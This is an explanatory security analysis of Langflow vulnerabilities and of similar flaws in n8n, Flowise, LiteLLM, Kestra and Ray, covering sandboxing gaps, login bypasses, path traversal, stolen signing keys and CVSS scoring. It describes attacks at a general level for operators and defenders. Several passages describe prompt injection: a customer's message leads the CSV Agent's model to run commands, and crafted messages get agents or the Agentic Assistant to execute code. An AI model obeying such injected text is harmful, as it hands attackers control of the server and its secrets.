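Langflow now offers a sandbox, but only for the Python Interpreter component and an older tool that does the same job. Langflow's *Sandbox backends* lists two built-in options. One runs the code in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The other runs it inside the Langflow process with no isolation.

This sandbox does not cover custom components. The server runs their code in its own process while it builds the flow, before it checks the sandbox setting. The virtual machine therefore would not have contained the attacker's code in CVE-2026-33017. It also would not have helped with the old code checker, which ran definitions inside the server process too.

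A sandbox around every component would have weakened these attacks considerably. The developers would have to move each component out of the main process and pass it only the data and secrets it needs. In the shop's support flow, an attacker who took over the order lookup would still get the database password, which the component needs to look up orders, but not the Slack token or the administrator's password. However, components would become slower and harder to write, since many expect direct access to the server's files and network.

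Running all of Langflow in a container is easier and protects other programs on the same machine. It does not separate an attacker's code from Langflow's secrets, because both are inside the container. Resecurity adds that the process in the official container typically runs as root, the account with the most permissions.

### Letting the public run only stored flows

A server that builds only stored flows prevents visitors from supplying code directly, as they could in CVE-2026-33017, but a stored flow can still turn a visitor's text into code.

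The CSV Agent component has this problem. It lets a language model answer questions about a spreadsheet, and according to OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4*, it always gave the model a tool for running Python. Suppose the shop adds this component to its public chat so that customers can ask about delivery prices. Without changing the shop's saved flow, a customer could write a message that persuades the model to run a command instead, a technique called prompt injection.

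The public endpoint's other inputs also need checking. After the developers had dealt with the caller's flow, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal, authorization* reported that the same endpoint accepted a list of files without checking it, which allowed a stranger to read files on the server.

Langflow has since adopted a stricter rule for public flows. The server checks each component's type and runs its own copy of the code for that type, ignoring any code in the flow. An attacker therefore can't run malicious code by labelling it as a trusted component. If the server does not recognise a type, it refuses to build the flow. This avoids the difficult task of judging whether a piece of code is safe.

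The rule can break legitimate public flows. If the shop's developer wrote the component for parcel numbers in the visual editor, the public chat stops working until an operator installs that component on the server. Operators can also turn on a setting that lets public flows run their stored code again. If custom code is otherwise allowed, the setting applies to every component in every public flow, so turning it on to fix one component removes the protection from all of them.

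### Three ways around the ban on custom code

An operator can also turn off custom code for everyone, including administrators. The server then runs only component code that the operator has installed or that came with Langflow, and it is supposed to block the built-in components that execute code. On August 24, 2026, IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* disclosed three flaws in versions up to 1.11.1 that show such restrictions did not always work.

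CVE-2026-18729 combined two omissions. The first was in the PythonFunction component, which runs a function that the user supplies and lacked the check that blocked other components of its kind. The second was in the mechanism that one Langflow flow uses to adjust the component settings of another flow it runs. The usual mechanism for adjusting settings blocks changes to any field that holds code, but this one blocked only changes to a field named exactly "code", so an attacker could put code into PythonFunction through a field with a different name.

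CVE-2026-19295 let attackers run code through the name of an input's type rather than through a code field. Each input in a flow has a type, such as text or a number, and the flow stores that type's name. Langflow passed the name to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data, which can evaluate a type name as a Python expression. An attacker could save a flow with malicious Python in place of the type name, then build a second flow that referred to the first. IBM rated this flaw 9.9, the highest of the three, although the attacker needed an account.

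CVE-2026-19286 let attackers without an account run Python on a Langflow server through Agent-to-Agent (A2A), a feature that lets external AI agents call a flow. Langflow's other public endpoints checked whether a flow contained components that execute code, but the A2A endpoint did not. A server was vulnerable if its operator had turned on A2A and published an agent flow that required no authentication.

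CVE-2026-18729 and CVE-2026-19295 each let anyone with an ordinary account run Python on a server whose operator had banned it. The ban still had some value, since it stopped users from simply typing code into the editor and forced attackers to find an obscure method. The A2A flaw is more worrying for a public server, although it affected only operators who had chosen to publish an agent without a login.

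These failures do not all have the same remedy. A single check immediately before Langflow executes component code would have blocked CVE-2026-19298, in which the flow-building endpoint did not verify the caller's identity. It would not have blocked CVE-2026-19295, in which the code ran inside Pydantic and never reached that point. A sandbox around the whole build would have limited the damage in both cases.

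The only remedy IBM offered for the three August flaws was upgrading to version 1.11.2, and it published the bulletin on CVE-2026-19298 four days later. Langflow still labels the ban on custom code a beta feature and tells operators not to make it their only safeguard in production.

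## Weak sessions, file handling and permission checks in Langflow

Attackers can take over a Langflow server without finding a flaw in the code that runs components. They may steal a login, read or write files outside the intended folder, or open something that belongs to another user. The flaws that allow these attacks are common in web programs, but they usually do more damage in Langflow.

Authentication is how a server establishes who is making a request, usually from a password, token or API key. Authorisation is how it decides what that person may do. When the shop's marketing assistant signs in to Langflow, the server authenticates them by checking their password. If they then try to open the personnel department's flow, the server should refuse, because they are not authorised to use it.

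A stolen Langflow session usually lets the thief run code, whereas a stolen customer session on the shop's website only lets them read that customer's orders and perhaps place new ones. Langflow sessions allow this because, before version 1.13.2, every user could write components unless the operator had restricted them. Authorisation failures can also let an attacker run code, for instance when an ordinary user gets around that restriction. Langflow's own checks no longer matter once an attacker's code is running inside the server process, because that code can read the database and the secret key directly.

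### CVE-2025-34291: a login stolen through the browser

Langflow fixed CVE-2025-3248 by putting its code checker behind a login. Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* describes how the company's researchers then looked for a way to get a login. API keys were unpromising because they exist only if a user creates them, and reading the token with a script inside Langflow's own pages would have required another flaw. The researchers instead got a logged-in user's browser to fetch a token for them.

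A browser stores small pieces of data called cookies for each website and attaches them to later requests to that site, so the user stays logged in from one page to the next. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a page on a different website makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. If the browser attaches the login cookie, the server may treat the request as the user's own.

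Langflow gives each user two tokens at login. The browser sends the access token with ordinary requests and uses the refresh token only to get a new access token when the old one expires. Langflow protected the access token fairly well. Browsers did not attach its cookie to most requests from other sites, and since version 1.5 most endpoints had required the token in a part of the request that browsers do not fill in automatically.

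The refresh token had much weaker protection. Langflow configured the token's cookie so that browsers would send it even with requests from other sites, and the cookie lasted up to a week. The endpoint that issued new tokens required only this cookie.

Suppose the shop's developer signs in to Langflow on Monday and opens a malicious web page on Thursday. The page makes the browser request new tokens from Langflow, and the browser attaches the refresh cookie. Langflow's permissive cross-origin (CORS) settings let the page read the returned tokens, so the page can send Python to the code checker as the developer. In Obsidian's demonstration, the attack took a few seconds and displayed the server's environment variables, where operators often keep secrets.

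The requests came from the developer's browser, so the attack could still have worked if the shop had moved Langflow to its internal network. A strong password would not have helped, since the developer had already logged in. The attacker did need to know or guess the server's address. Browsers send this cookie only over encrypted (HTTPS) connections, so a server that used plain HTTP would normally have been safe from this attack.

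Corgea points out that any of three ordinary defences should have stopped the attack. The browser could have withheld the cookie, the server could have refused requests from unknown sites, or the refresh endpoint could have required a value available only to Langflow's own pages.

The developers first tried to fix the problem by changing the visual editor, but this had no effect on the cookie, which the server sets. Version 1.6.0 then let operators restrict which sites could send requests, but did not change the default. Obsidian suspected that the developers were reluctant to tighten the settings because a stricter cookie could break the login for operators who host the editor and the server on different sites.

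The developers planned safer defaults for both the cookie and the CORS settings in version 1.7. CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a government alert that attackers were exploiting the flaw, lists only 1.6.9 and earlier as affected. However, IBM's description of a later flaw, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026), still mentions permissive CORS settings in versions up to 1.10.0. Restricting the cookie would break this attack, but other attacks could still use the permissive CORS settings.

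### CVE-2026-5027: an upload saved wherever the sender chose

When a user uploads a file to Langflow, the browser sends the file's contents and its name. In CVE-2026-5027, the name determined where on the disk the server saved the file, when the server should have treated it only as a label.

File names can include a notation that means "the folder above this one". In an attack called path traversal, an attacker could repeat this notation to make the server write files outside the uploads folder, in any folder where it had permission to write. The Hacker News reported that Tenable, the security company that found the flaw, tried three times to contact Langflow's maintainers before publishing it.

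To run code by saving a file, an attacker has to put the file where a program will later load it as code. For example, they could replace one of Langflow's own Python files or add a job to the operating system's scheduler. How much they can overwrite depends on the permissions of the account that runs Langflow.

An attacker could also use an upload flaw like CVE-2026-5027 to put a malicious module where the code checker would load it, the step that Sunkavally's team had been unable to complete.

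The upload endpoint required a login, so the attacker needed an account or a server with auto-login on. But a login requirement is not the right defense against this attack, because the marketing assistant who needs to upload a price list should not also be able to replace a Python file. The server can prevent this by choosing its own name for the stored file and keeping the user's filename only for display, or by working out where the file would be saved and refusing any location outside the uploads folder.

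### CVE-2026-33497: a picture request that returned the signing key

Langflow shows profile pictures on its login screen, so the endpoint that serves them has to work without a login. The endpoint built a file path by joining a folder name and a file name from the request to the location of the pictures. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026), it did not check that the path was still inside the pictures folder.

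A stranger could therefore read any file that the Langflow process could open. The most useful file held Langflow's secret key, which the server used to sign login tokens.

Each token records which user it belongs to and when it expires. Langflow computes a signature from this information and the secret key, and attaches it to the token. When a request includes the token, the server recomputes the signature and accepts the token if the two match. Someone who has the key can therefore create a validly signed token for the administrator without knowing any password, and the server cannot distinguish it from one it issued.

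Version 1.7.1 stopped strangers from reading the file, but CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* warns that a key stolen before the upgrade can still be used to sign valid administrator tokens afterwards. The operator has to change the key, which cancels every existing login.

Langflow also uses the key to encrypt saved credentials, so if the operator changes it, the server cannot read them until the operator re-encrypts or re-enters them. Replacing the credentials is safer. An attacker who read the key may also have copied the database, if Langflow kept it in a file on the same machine, and could then decrypt the shop's model and database credentials elsewhere, even after the operator changes the key.

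The fix in version 1.7.1 rejected "..", the notation for the folder above, and checked that the final path began with the path of the permitted folder. Because this check only compared text, a path to a folder named "pictures-old" could pass a check meant for "pictures". Version 1.9.0 compares the actual folders instead. CrowdSec does not report that anyone got around the first fix.

CrowdSec, which collects attack reports from its customers' machines, saw requests that matched this flaw from 275 addresses between August 19 and 31, 2026. It cannot tell how many came from researchers, or whether any server returned a key. More than half of the addresses it examined belonged to Amazon's cloud, where one person can rent many. Most of the requests came in a burst over a few days, and CrowdSec thinks this may have been an attempt to collect keys for later use. If so, an operator still has reason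 to change the key after the requests stop.

### CVE-2026-55255: one user running another user's flow

Langflow has an endpoint that lets a program send a question to a flow and receive its response. The program identifies itself with an API key and specifies the flow by its ID. In CVE-2026-55255, Langflow authenticated the caller but did not properly check who owned the flow.

Kodem's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) traces the mistake to the function that finds the flow. When a request gave a flow's ID, the function looked up the flow without checking its owner. This is an insecure direct object reference, a flaw in which knowing an object's ID is enough to use it.

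According to Langflow's advisory, as reproduced by Corgea, an attacker could run any flow belonging to another user. For example, suppose the personnel department has a flow that answers managers' questions about sick leave. A marketing employee has a valid Langflow account but should not see this information. With the flow's ID, the employee could have run the flow and got answers about a colleague.

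This could lead to code execution if the flow includes an agent with a tool for running Python, since the attacker could write a message that gets the agent to use it. Otherwise, the attacker can retrieve whatever the flow can look up or trigger whatever it does, such as sending an email.

On many servers, the missing ownership check gave attackers little new access, because ordinary users could already write Python that reached other users' credentials. The flaw mattered most where the operator had restricted custom code and relied on Langflow to keep departments apart. Even on other servers, an attacker might prefer to exploit it, because running an existing flow resembles normal use and requires no knowledge of how the server stores its data.

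Published records differ on which Langflow version first fixed the flaw. Kodem gives 1.9.1, Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) gives 1.9.2, and NVD's *CVE-2026-55255*, the US government's record, contains both. An operator still on 1.9.1 should assume the fix came in 1.9.2.

### CVE-2026-9198: from auto-login to code execution

To exploit CVE-2025-34291, an attacker had to steal a user's login. With auto-login on, however, Langflow issued a login to anyone who requested one. CVE-2026-9198 combined auto-login with the code checker.

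The attacker requested an auto-login session, received an administrator's token, and used it to submit a function definition to the checker, which ran parts of the definition while looking for mistakes. Researchers had already exploited two such parts, decorators and default values. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) adds a third, annotations, which describe what type of value each argument should have and which Python can also evaluate.

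IBM also gave each half its own CVE number. CVE-2026-9103 covers the endpoint that issued administrator tokens, and CVE-2026-8481 covers the checker that ran code for any logged-in user. An operator who sees all three entries in a vulnerability list could therefore think a server has three independent problems.

Auto-login was on by default until version 1.13, so an operator who never touched the setting cannot assume an older server is safe from the chain. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) links to the version 1.12.8 code that shows this default. Safe Security's *CVE-2026-9198*, however, states that versions from 1.5 to 1.10.0 were exploitable only if the operator had explicitly turned auto-login on.

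According to IBM's bulletin, version 1.10.1 fixes CVE-2026-9198. That version stopped the code checker from executing function definitions, which removed the second step of the chain, but the first step remained in some form. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) reports that earlier fixes had shortened the life of the tokens but still let an anonymous visitor obtain a session. A visitor with an administrator's session did not need the checker to run code, because Langflow lets administrators write and run components.

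### The October 2026 bulletin

On October 28, 2026, IBM published a bulletin on four more flaws, all of which affect versions 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Version 1.13.0 fixes them, and IBM offers no workaround.

Two of the four flaws score 9.8 and require no account. CVE-2026-93680 lets an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 lets an attacker run code. The Hacker News quotes IBM describing one of the four as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control". Another involves how Langflow lists its tools for AI agents through MCP.

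Trent explains how an attacker could combine the two critical flaws. The attacker gets an administrator's session through auto-login and uses it to connect to Langflow's MCP endpoint, whose tools include some for creating and running flows. The attacker uses them to build a flow containing a custom component, and the server runs the component's Python code. In this account, the attack is much like CVE-2026-9198, except that the code runs through MCP instead of the code checker.

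If Trent is right, turning off auto-login would block the attack, but IBM's bulletin does not say whether it would. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing attacks, connects to the MCP endpoint without credentials and lists the available tools, but does not run any code. Its author tested it on version 1.8.4 with auto-login on, so the test does not show what would happen with auto-login off. Operators who have already turned the setting off should therefore still upgrade.

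The other two flaws require an account. CVE-2026-110193, which scores 8.8, lets an ordinary user get Langflow's Agentic Assistant to produce or submit component code that runs operating system commands. Trent attributes this to Langflow's code scan failing to block dangerous patterns. CVE-2026-110192, which scores 6.5, exposes credentials that Langflow did not protect well enough.

Langflow 1.12.8 still has all four flaws, though operators could easily assume otherwise because it was released on the same day as 1.13.0. An operator who chose the smaller update to avoid the change in login settings would have stayed vulnerable. At the start of November, neither of the two critical flaws was in CISA's catalog, and Trent knew of no publicly confirmed attacks.

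IBM published records for 29 other Langflow flaws on October 29, and on December 3 it disclosed one that also affects version 1.13.0. According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-127067* (2026), Langflow did not keep the names it used for users' storage separate from those for flows' storage. When names collided, a logged-in attacker could read or change data without permission, or make the service unavailable. The flaw is another authorisation failure and has a score of 8.8. Intruder's automated summary gives 1.13.1 as the first version that separates the names, so an operator who upgraded because of the October bulletin has to upgrade again.

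### Do severity scores mislead when flaws combine?

None of the three weaknesses combined in CVE-2025-34291 looked urgent alone, and Obsidian calls them "individually minor configuration choices". The permissive CORS settings were of little use to an attacker without the refresh cookie, because requests from other sites carried no usable login. Another site could have triggered a refresh without those CORS settings, but it could not have read the new tokens. The code checker ran Python only for logged-in users, who could run Python anyway.

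A reviewer who scored each weakness separately could reasonably have ranked all three near the bottom of the list. Neither the highest score nor the average would have shown that a single visit to a web page could make the operator lose control of the server.

The published score avoids this problem because it covers the whole chain. VulnCheck's *Langflow <= 1.6.9 CORS Misconfiguration to Token Hijack & RCE* rates the chain 9.4. That score treats the attacker as needing no account, since the victim supplies the login, and includes serious harm to other systems connected to Langflow. In this case, scoring was misleading only until someone recognised the combination, but it could not help anyone find it.

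Even a score for a whole chain depends on which version of the CVSS scoring system is used. VulnCheck used version 4, while fixed-intel's *CVE-2025-34291*, an entry on a vulnerability-tracking site, lists 8.8 under version 3. Scores of 9 and above count as critical, so a company that repairs critical flaws first would have treated the attack as less urgent under version 3 than under version 4.

The other flaws show different ways in which a score can fail to match the danger on a particular server:

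| Flaw | Published score | What the score can hide |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-5027 | 8.8 | It assumes that the attacker has an account, which auto-login provides |
| CVE-2026-33497 | 8.7 in CVSS 4, 7.5 in CVSS 3.1 | The stolen file lets the attacker log in as administrator |
| CVE-2026-55255 | 9.9, later 8.4 | Attackers used it despite the lower score |
| CVE-2026-9198 | 9.8 | One half of the chain scores 9.9 |

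CVE-2026-33497 has a lower score because, under CVSS 3.1, it counts as a flaw that exposes data but does not let the attacker change anything. That is accurate for the request itself, but the exposed data includes a key that gives access to the administrator's account, and the administrator can run code.

OSV's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026) shows that the flaw's later score rates the attack as more complex, probably because an attacker must learn the ID of someone else's flow, though the record gives no reason for the change. CISA still added this flaw to its catalog while leaving out some with higher scores.

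CVE-2026-9198, the full attack chain, has a lower severity score than its second half, CVE-2026-8481, which Intruder's *CVE-2026-8481* (2026) lists at 9.9. This is odd because the chain requires no account and the second half does, so the chain should be at least as serious. The scores differ because IBM decided that CVE-2026-8481 could affect systems beyond Langflow, which raises its score, but did not decide the same about the chain, although both run the same code on the same server.

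The scores are still useful despite these examples. Every flaw in the table scores at least 7, the threshold for a high rating in CVSS, so an operator who promptly fixed everything rated high or critical would have fixed all of them, along with CVE-2025-34291. The scores are misleading mainly when an operator uses them to decide which of these flaws can wait. Langflow operators seldom need to make that choice, because one upgrade usually fixes many flaws.

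An operator who has to postpone an upgrade can learn more from what each flaw would give an attacker on that server than from its CVSS score. Depending on the settings, a session, a signing key or the ability to write a file may each be enough to run code. If only one person has an account and auto-login is off, the operator might reasonably wait a few days to fix CVE-2026-55255. The operator should not delay fixing CVE-2026-33497 if strangers can reach the login page, even though its CVSS 3.1 score is lower.

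## Similar weaknesses in n8n, Flowise, Ray and LiteLLM

Langflow's developers have repeatedly had to fix the same kinds of mistakes, either because they were careless or because this type of tool is hard to secure. If this type of tool is hard to secure, similar tools with unrelated code should have flaws with the same causes. If carelessness is mainly to blame, Langflow should have far more of these flaws than similar tools that researchers have examined equally closely, or attackers should have broken into a far larger share of its servers.

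The other products differ enough from Langflow for this test. Langflow is written in Python, whereas n8n and Flowise run on JavaScript. Ray spreads a computation across many machines, and LiteLLM passes requests from a company's applications to AI models, so neither is an orchestration tool.

### n8n: a form that exposed the server's own files

Tang and colleagues explain that an n8n workflow starts with a trigger, which supplies the first data. The trigger can be a web form, which a company might use to collect job applications or customers' screenshots. Like Langflow's shareable Playground, such a form is often meant for strangers.

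*Ni8mare* (Attias, 2026) describes how a stranger could use a form to read files on an n8n server (CVE-2026-21858). Every web request that carries data has a content type, a label that states the data's format, and n8n used this label to choose how to read the request. If the label indicated a file upload, a specialised library saved the file under a random name and recorded its location. For any other label, a general-purpose reader accepted whatever data the sender wrote, which could include a fake record of an uploaded file.

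The code behind the form did not check the label, so it accepted records that the upload library had not created. An attacker could therefore send a record that pointed to a file already on the server, and n8n would copy that file into the workflow as if the attacker had uploaded it. n8n's chat trigger did check the label, so the developers knew about the precaution but left it out of the form code.

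Attias, a researcher at the security company Cyera, demonstrated the attack on a company knowledge base where employees add documents through a form and ask a chatbot about them. The attacker made n8n add its own user database to the documents, then asked the chatbot for the administrator's details. A second request added the file containing the server's signing key. With these details and the key, the attacker could forge an administrator's session and create a workflow with a built-in step that runs operating system commands.

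n8n (2026) described the danger more narrowly in its own advisory. It called a server potentially vulnerable if an active workflow started with a form and ended with a page that returned a file. Attias got the stolen data back through a chatbot, so operators whose forms returned no files could not assume they were safe.

n8n acknowledged Attias's report within a day and released the fix, version 1.121.0, nine days after the report, on November 18, 2025. Attias published the details the following January. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10, and Attias estimated that it affected 100,000 servers. That estimate does not show how many had a suitable form that strangers could open, and Attias did not report any attacks.

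### n8n: expressions that escaped their limits

Attackers did use another n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, even though exploiting it requires an account. Users can fill in a workflow's settings with expressions, which are short pieces of code that compute a value. The online shop could use one to insert an order number into a Slack message. n8n tries to limit what expressions can do, but a user could write one that escaped these limits and ran code with the server's permissions.

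MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613* recommends updating to a version with stricter limits. It advises administrators who cannot update immediately to let only "fully trusted users" create and edit workflows. In practice, this is close to Langflow's old position that anyone who can edit a flow can program the server. n8n had tried harder than Langflow to contain its users' code, but according to SC Media, researchers disclosed two more critical escapes from n8n's sandbox in early 2026, along with flaws in its expression engine and its Python step.

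Akamai, a network and security company, recorded the first known attacks on CVE-2025-68613 in its honeypots in January 2026. They came from Zerobot, malware that was also hijacking home routers. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on March 11, according to Intel 471, a threat intelligence company. The honeypot records don't show how often Zerobot had the login it needed to exploit the flaw on a real server.

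Censys counted more than 100,000 potentially vulnerable n8n instances in December 2025, and Shadowserver counted 24,607 on February 5, 2026, SC Media reported. Intel 471 found 71,537 exposed instances, vulnerable or not, in mid-March. The counts used different methods, so the drop from 100,000 to 24,607 is not evidence that three quarters of operators had updated.

Dataminr, which sells warnings about emerging threats, describes an attack that combines the two n8n flaws. A stranger uses the form flaw to get an administrator's session, then uses the expression flaw (CVE-2025-68613) to run code. Attias did not need the expression flaw, because an administrator could already run commands with a built-in step. Fixing only that flaw would not have stopped Attias's attack.

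### Flowise: settings that ran as code

Flowise's CustomMCP component connects a chatbot to an MCP server of the user's choice. The user enters the connection settings as text, which Flowise ran as JavaScript instead of only reading it as data. This flaw, CVE-2025-59528, also scores 10.

As with Langflow, the risk depends largely on whether the server requires a login. According to SonicWall, a security company, an attacker needs a valid API token if authentication is on. If it is off, anyone who can connect to the server can run code on it. Removing CustomMCP from the shop's chatbot would not have helped, because the attacker only needed the component to be available on the server, and standard installations include it.

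VulnCheck's canaries eventually recorded attacks on the flaw, all from one address on the Starlink satellite network, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528 for remote code execution*. The single address suggests one person or group rather than a broad campaign, at least on the first day. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said that 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise instances were then on the public internet. That count includes every version, with or without a login.

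The attacks were not Flowise's first. Attackers had already exploited two other Flowise flaws, CVE-2025-8943 and CVE-2025-26319.

### LiteLLM and two newer cases

A company with several AI applications can send all their requests through LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards each one to the right model provider. The gateway therefore holds the provider keys for all the applications. Microsoft's *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (2026) reconstructs break-ins at a LiteLLM gateway and two other AI servers.

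LiteLLM has endpoints for testing connections to MCP tools. In one form of MCP, the client starts the tool as a program on its own machine, so the test request includes the command to run. CVE-2026-42271 let any logged-in user run commands this way. A second flaw, CVE-2026-48710, was in Starlette, a Python library for web servers, which did not properly check a request's Host header, the part that names the intended website. In some configurations, this let attackers without an account bypass LiteLLM's login and use the first flaw to run commands remotely.

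Microsoft is highly confident that the intruder entered through the exposed gateway, but says only that the evidence is consistent with the use of these two flaws. The intruder collected keys and passwords from the running gateway, then used one of them to copy more keys from its database. The intruder also installed a cryptocurrency miner, removed rival miners, and added an SSH key (a credential for remote login) to return later. Microsoft does not say how many LiteLLM gateways are exposed.

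An operator who followed only LiteLLM's own security notices could have missed the Starlette flaw. Fixing either flaw would have blocked the combined attack, but a user with an ordinary login could still have exploited an unpatched LiteLLM.

The second break-in was on a server running Kestra, a workflow tool that is closer to Langflow. Microsoft attributes the entry to CVE-2026-49869, which lets an outsider bypass the login. The attacker could then create a workflow that ran a shell script, which is a normal use of Kestra. The operator had also given Kestra access to Docker's control channel, so the attacker could read the settings of the machine's other containers, which often contain passwords. The attacker then installed a miner.

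The third server ran RAGFlow, which answers questions from a company's documents. The server first fetched a web address supplied by the attacker, probably as a test, and ran the attacker's code several days later. The attacker changed RAGFlow's startup files so the program would copy each new model key as a user entered it. Replacing the stolen keys would not have been enough, because the altered program would have copied the replacements too.

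Microsoft could not determine which RAGFlow flaw the attacker used. It lists several candidates, including one in which RAGFlow treats a user's text as a template containing code and one that lets a crafted document overwrite files. Microsoft chose these three cases from its own investigations, so they do not show how common such break-ins are.

### Ray: is a missing login a vulnerability?

Ray is an open-source framework for running programs on a cluster, a group of machines that work together. A user submits a job, and Ray divides the work among the machines. For years, Ray had no login of its own, so anyone who could connect to a cluster could submit a job containing any code. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists this behaviour as CVE-2023-48022 and marks it as disputed (*CVE-2023-48022 Detail*).

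Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, argued in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that the missing login is not a vulnerability. A vulnerability normally lets someone do what the operator has forbidden, but Ray is meant to run the code that users send it. Anyone the operator allows to connect to the cluster is therefore supposed to be able to run code, and gains nothing from the missing login. Anyscale expects operators to control who can connect through their network, outside the cluster, and it told users to keep untrusted machines out. Sunkavally had a similar reason for doubting some of Langflow's early CVEs.

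Anyscale also worried that a login could make users less safe, because they might trust it and stop isolating their clusters even though it offered only "the facade of security". Ray has since added a login that uses a shared token, but its documentation warns that the token never expires and that eavesdroppers can read it on an unencrypted connection. Anyscale's concern is reasonable, since an operator who puts a cluster on the internet because it has a login could be in more danger than one who keeps it isolated.

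*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) replies that many users put Ray on the internet anyway. The authors' company, Oligo Security, saw attackers exploiting the missing login in late 2023, and reported in March 2024 that the attackers had compromised thousands of servers. Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022* instead describes hundreds of clusters with hundreds to thousands of servers each, which would be at least tens of thousands of machines. *ShadowRay 2.0* puts the number of exposed Ray servers at more than 230,000 by November 2025, up from a few thousand when Oligo first looked. Some of these were honeypots, and the paper does not say how many accepted jobs from strangers.

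Attackers were running a new campaign at that time. They sent many clusters a small job that made each one contact a server the attackers monitored, which showed them where their code would run. On a vulnerable cluster, they used Ray's own scheduler to start their program on every machine, without needing to break anything in Ray. They mined cryptocurrency, often on costly graphics processors, and limited their use of the main processors to about 60% so the owners would be less likely to notice.

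Lumelsky and Elbaz also point out that operators had no patched version to install, because Anyscale did not consider the behaviour a flaw. Operators had to find and correct their own network settings, and those who had missed the original warning were probably the least likely to do so.

Anyscale's argument holds for users the operator meant to let in, but it does not justify leaving out the login, because the victims were operators who had let everyone in by mistake. Anyscale could have protected many of them with a safer default, and its own hosted clusters already required authentication.

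A later Ray flaw, CVE-2025-62593, could be exploited even when operators had followed the advice to isolate Ray from the network. Saglam, who works at Anyscale, explains the attack in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (2026). A developer runs Ray on a laptop that can't be reached from the internet, then visits a malicious web page. Ray tried to reject requests from web pages by checking how the browser identified itself, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that information. The attacker also used DNS rebinding, which changes the address behind a website's name so that the browser treats the malicious site and the local copy of Ray as one site. The page could then submit a job to Ray.

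Ray 2.52.0 fixed this flaw in November 2025, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog on August 17, 2026. Saglam writes that a token would also have stopped the attack, because the page could not read or guess it. Requiring a login can therefore protect even a cluster that is not exposed to the internet.

### How Ray's default changed

Anyscale did not consider the missing login a bug, but in 2023 it had promised to add a login as an extra layer of protection. In March 2024, after Oligo reported the attacks, Anyscale released a tool that checks whether a cluster is reachable from outside.

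Ray 2.52.0 added the login but left it off by default. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, incorrectly called it "opt-out", which would mean it was on unless the operator disabled it. VulnCheck recorded the default as a vulnerability in its own right, with a score of 9.3, in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*. The login was still off by default in August 2026, almost three years after the promise.

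Ray 2.59 turns the login on when a program starts a new cluster on its own machine. If an operator starts a cluster by command without having created a token, that version only prints a warning. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, the login is on for every cluster from that release onward, and the command fails without a token. Operators can still turn the login off, but Ray warns them that anyone who can reach the cluster can then run code on it.

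Anyscale delayed the new default partly because every machine in a cluster, and every program that connects to it, needs the same token. An upgrade that changed the default could therefore stop a working cluster.

 Saglam's 2025 announcement gave easier migration as the reason for introducing the login in stages.

### The same causes in unrelated code

Most of these flaws have a close counterpart in Langflow:

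| Flaw | Cause | What the attacker needed | Closest match in Langflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| n8n, CVE-2026-21858 | The form trusted a file location supplied by the sender | A reachable form whose workflow revealed the file | CVE-2026-33497, which also exposed a signing key |
| n8n, CVE-2025-68613 | Expressions could escape their limits | An account that could edit workflows | CVE-2026-19295, in which a type name could contain code |
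| Flowise, CVE-2025-59528 | The server ran connection settings as code | An API token, or nothing if the login was off | CVE-2025-3248, in which a code checker ran the code |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42271 with CVE-2026-48710 | A connection test could run commands, and a second flaw bypassed the login | Access to a gateway with an affected configuration | CVE-2026-9198, which combined auto-login with the code checker |
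| Kestra, CVE-2026-49869 | Strangers could bypass the login | Access to the server | CVE-2026-93680, another login bypass |
| Ray, CVE-2023-48022 | Ray accepted jobs without a login | Access to the cluster | Auto-login |

Many of these mistakes also occur in ordinary web applications. But an intruder who gets past the login in n8n, Kestra or Ray can usually use the product's normal features to run code, as in Langflow.

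The similarity may be somewhat exaggerated, because researchers who find a mistake in one tool tend to look for it in others and are less likely to notice flaws unique to one tool. Still, the developers of these products made similar mistakes independently, which is good evidence that the type of tool is part of the problem.

### Does Langflow have more flaws than the others?

VulnCheck's list contained twelve exploited Langflow flaws in August 2026. CVE-2025-59528 was only the third known exploited flaw in Flowise, although Flowise had roughly twice as many instances on the internet as the 7,000 reported for Langflow. These counts are not a direct comparison of the two tools' security, because they come from different dates and depend on more than code quality.

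Popular programs attract more researchers and attackers, and one discovery often leads to others, as CVE-2025-3248 did in Langflow. A program that gets less attention could have just as many flaws, still undiscovered. VulnCheck runs canaries for Langflow, so it is also more likely to notice attacks on Langflow than on a product it does not monitor this way.

A developer's reporting habits also affect the count. IBM published records for 29 Langflow flaws in one day, which may reflect a thorough review as much as poor code. If everyone had accepted Anyscale's view of Ray, the count would leave out the missing login behind thousands of break-ins. The attack on RAGFlow would not add to a list of exploited flaws, because Microsoft could not identify the flaw the attackers used.

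The published counts cannot show whether Langflow's code is worse than its competitors', because they are based on neither of two fairer methods: having the same researchers spend equal time on each program, or measuring the share of each product's exposed servers that attackers had entered.

Better evidence against Langflow comes from how its developers handled particular problems. They were slow to turn off auto-login by default, and their first fix to the code checker was only partial. Anyscale was also slow to change an unsafe default, while n8n fixed its form flaw in nine days. But even with n8n, the shop would still have had to install that fix before an attacker found its forms.

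## The secrets an orchestration server holds

An intruder who runs code on an orchestration server can copy the credentials it holds. Many of these credentials work from any computer, so the intruder can keep stealing data from a shop's order database or using its model account after the shop has repaired the server.

### Where the secrets sit

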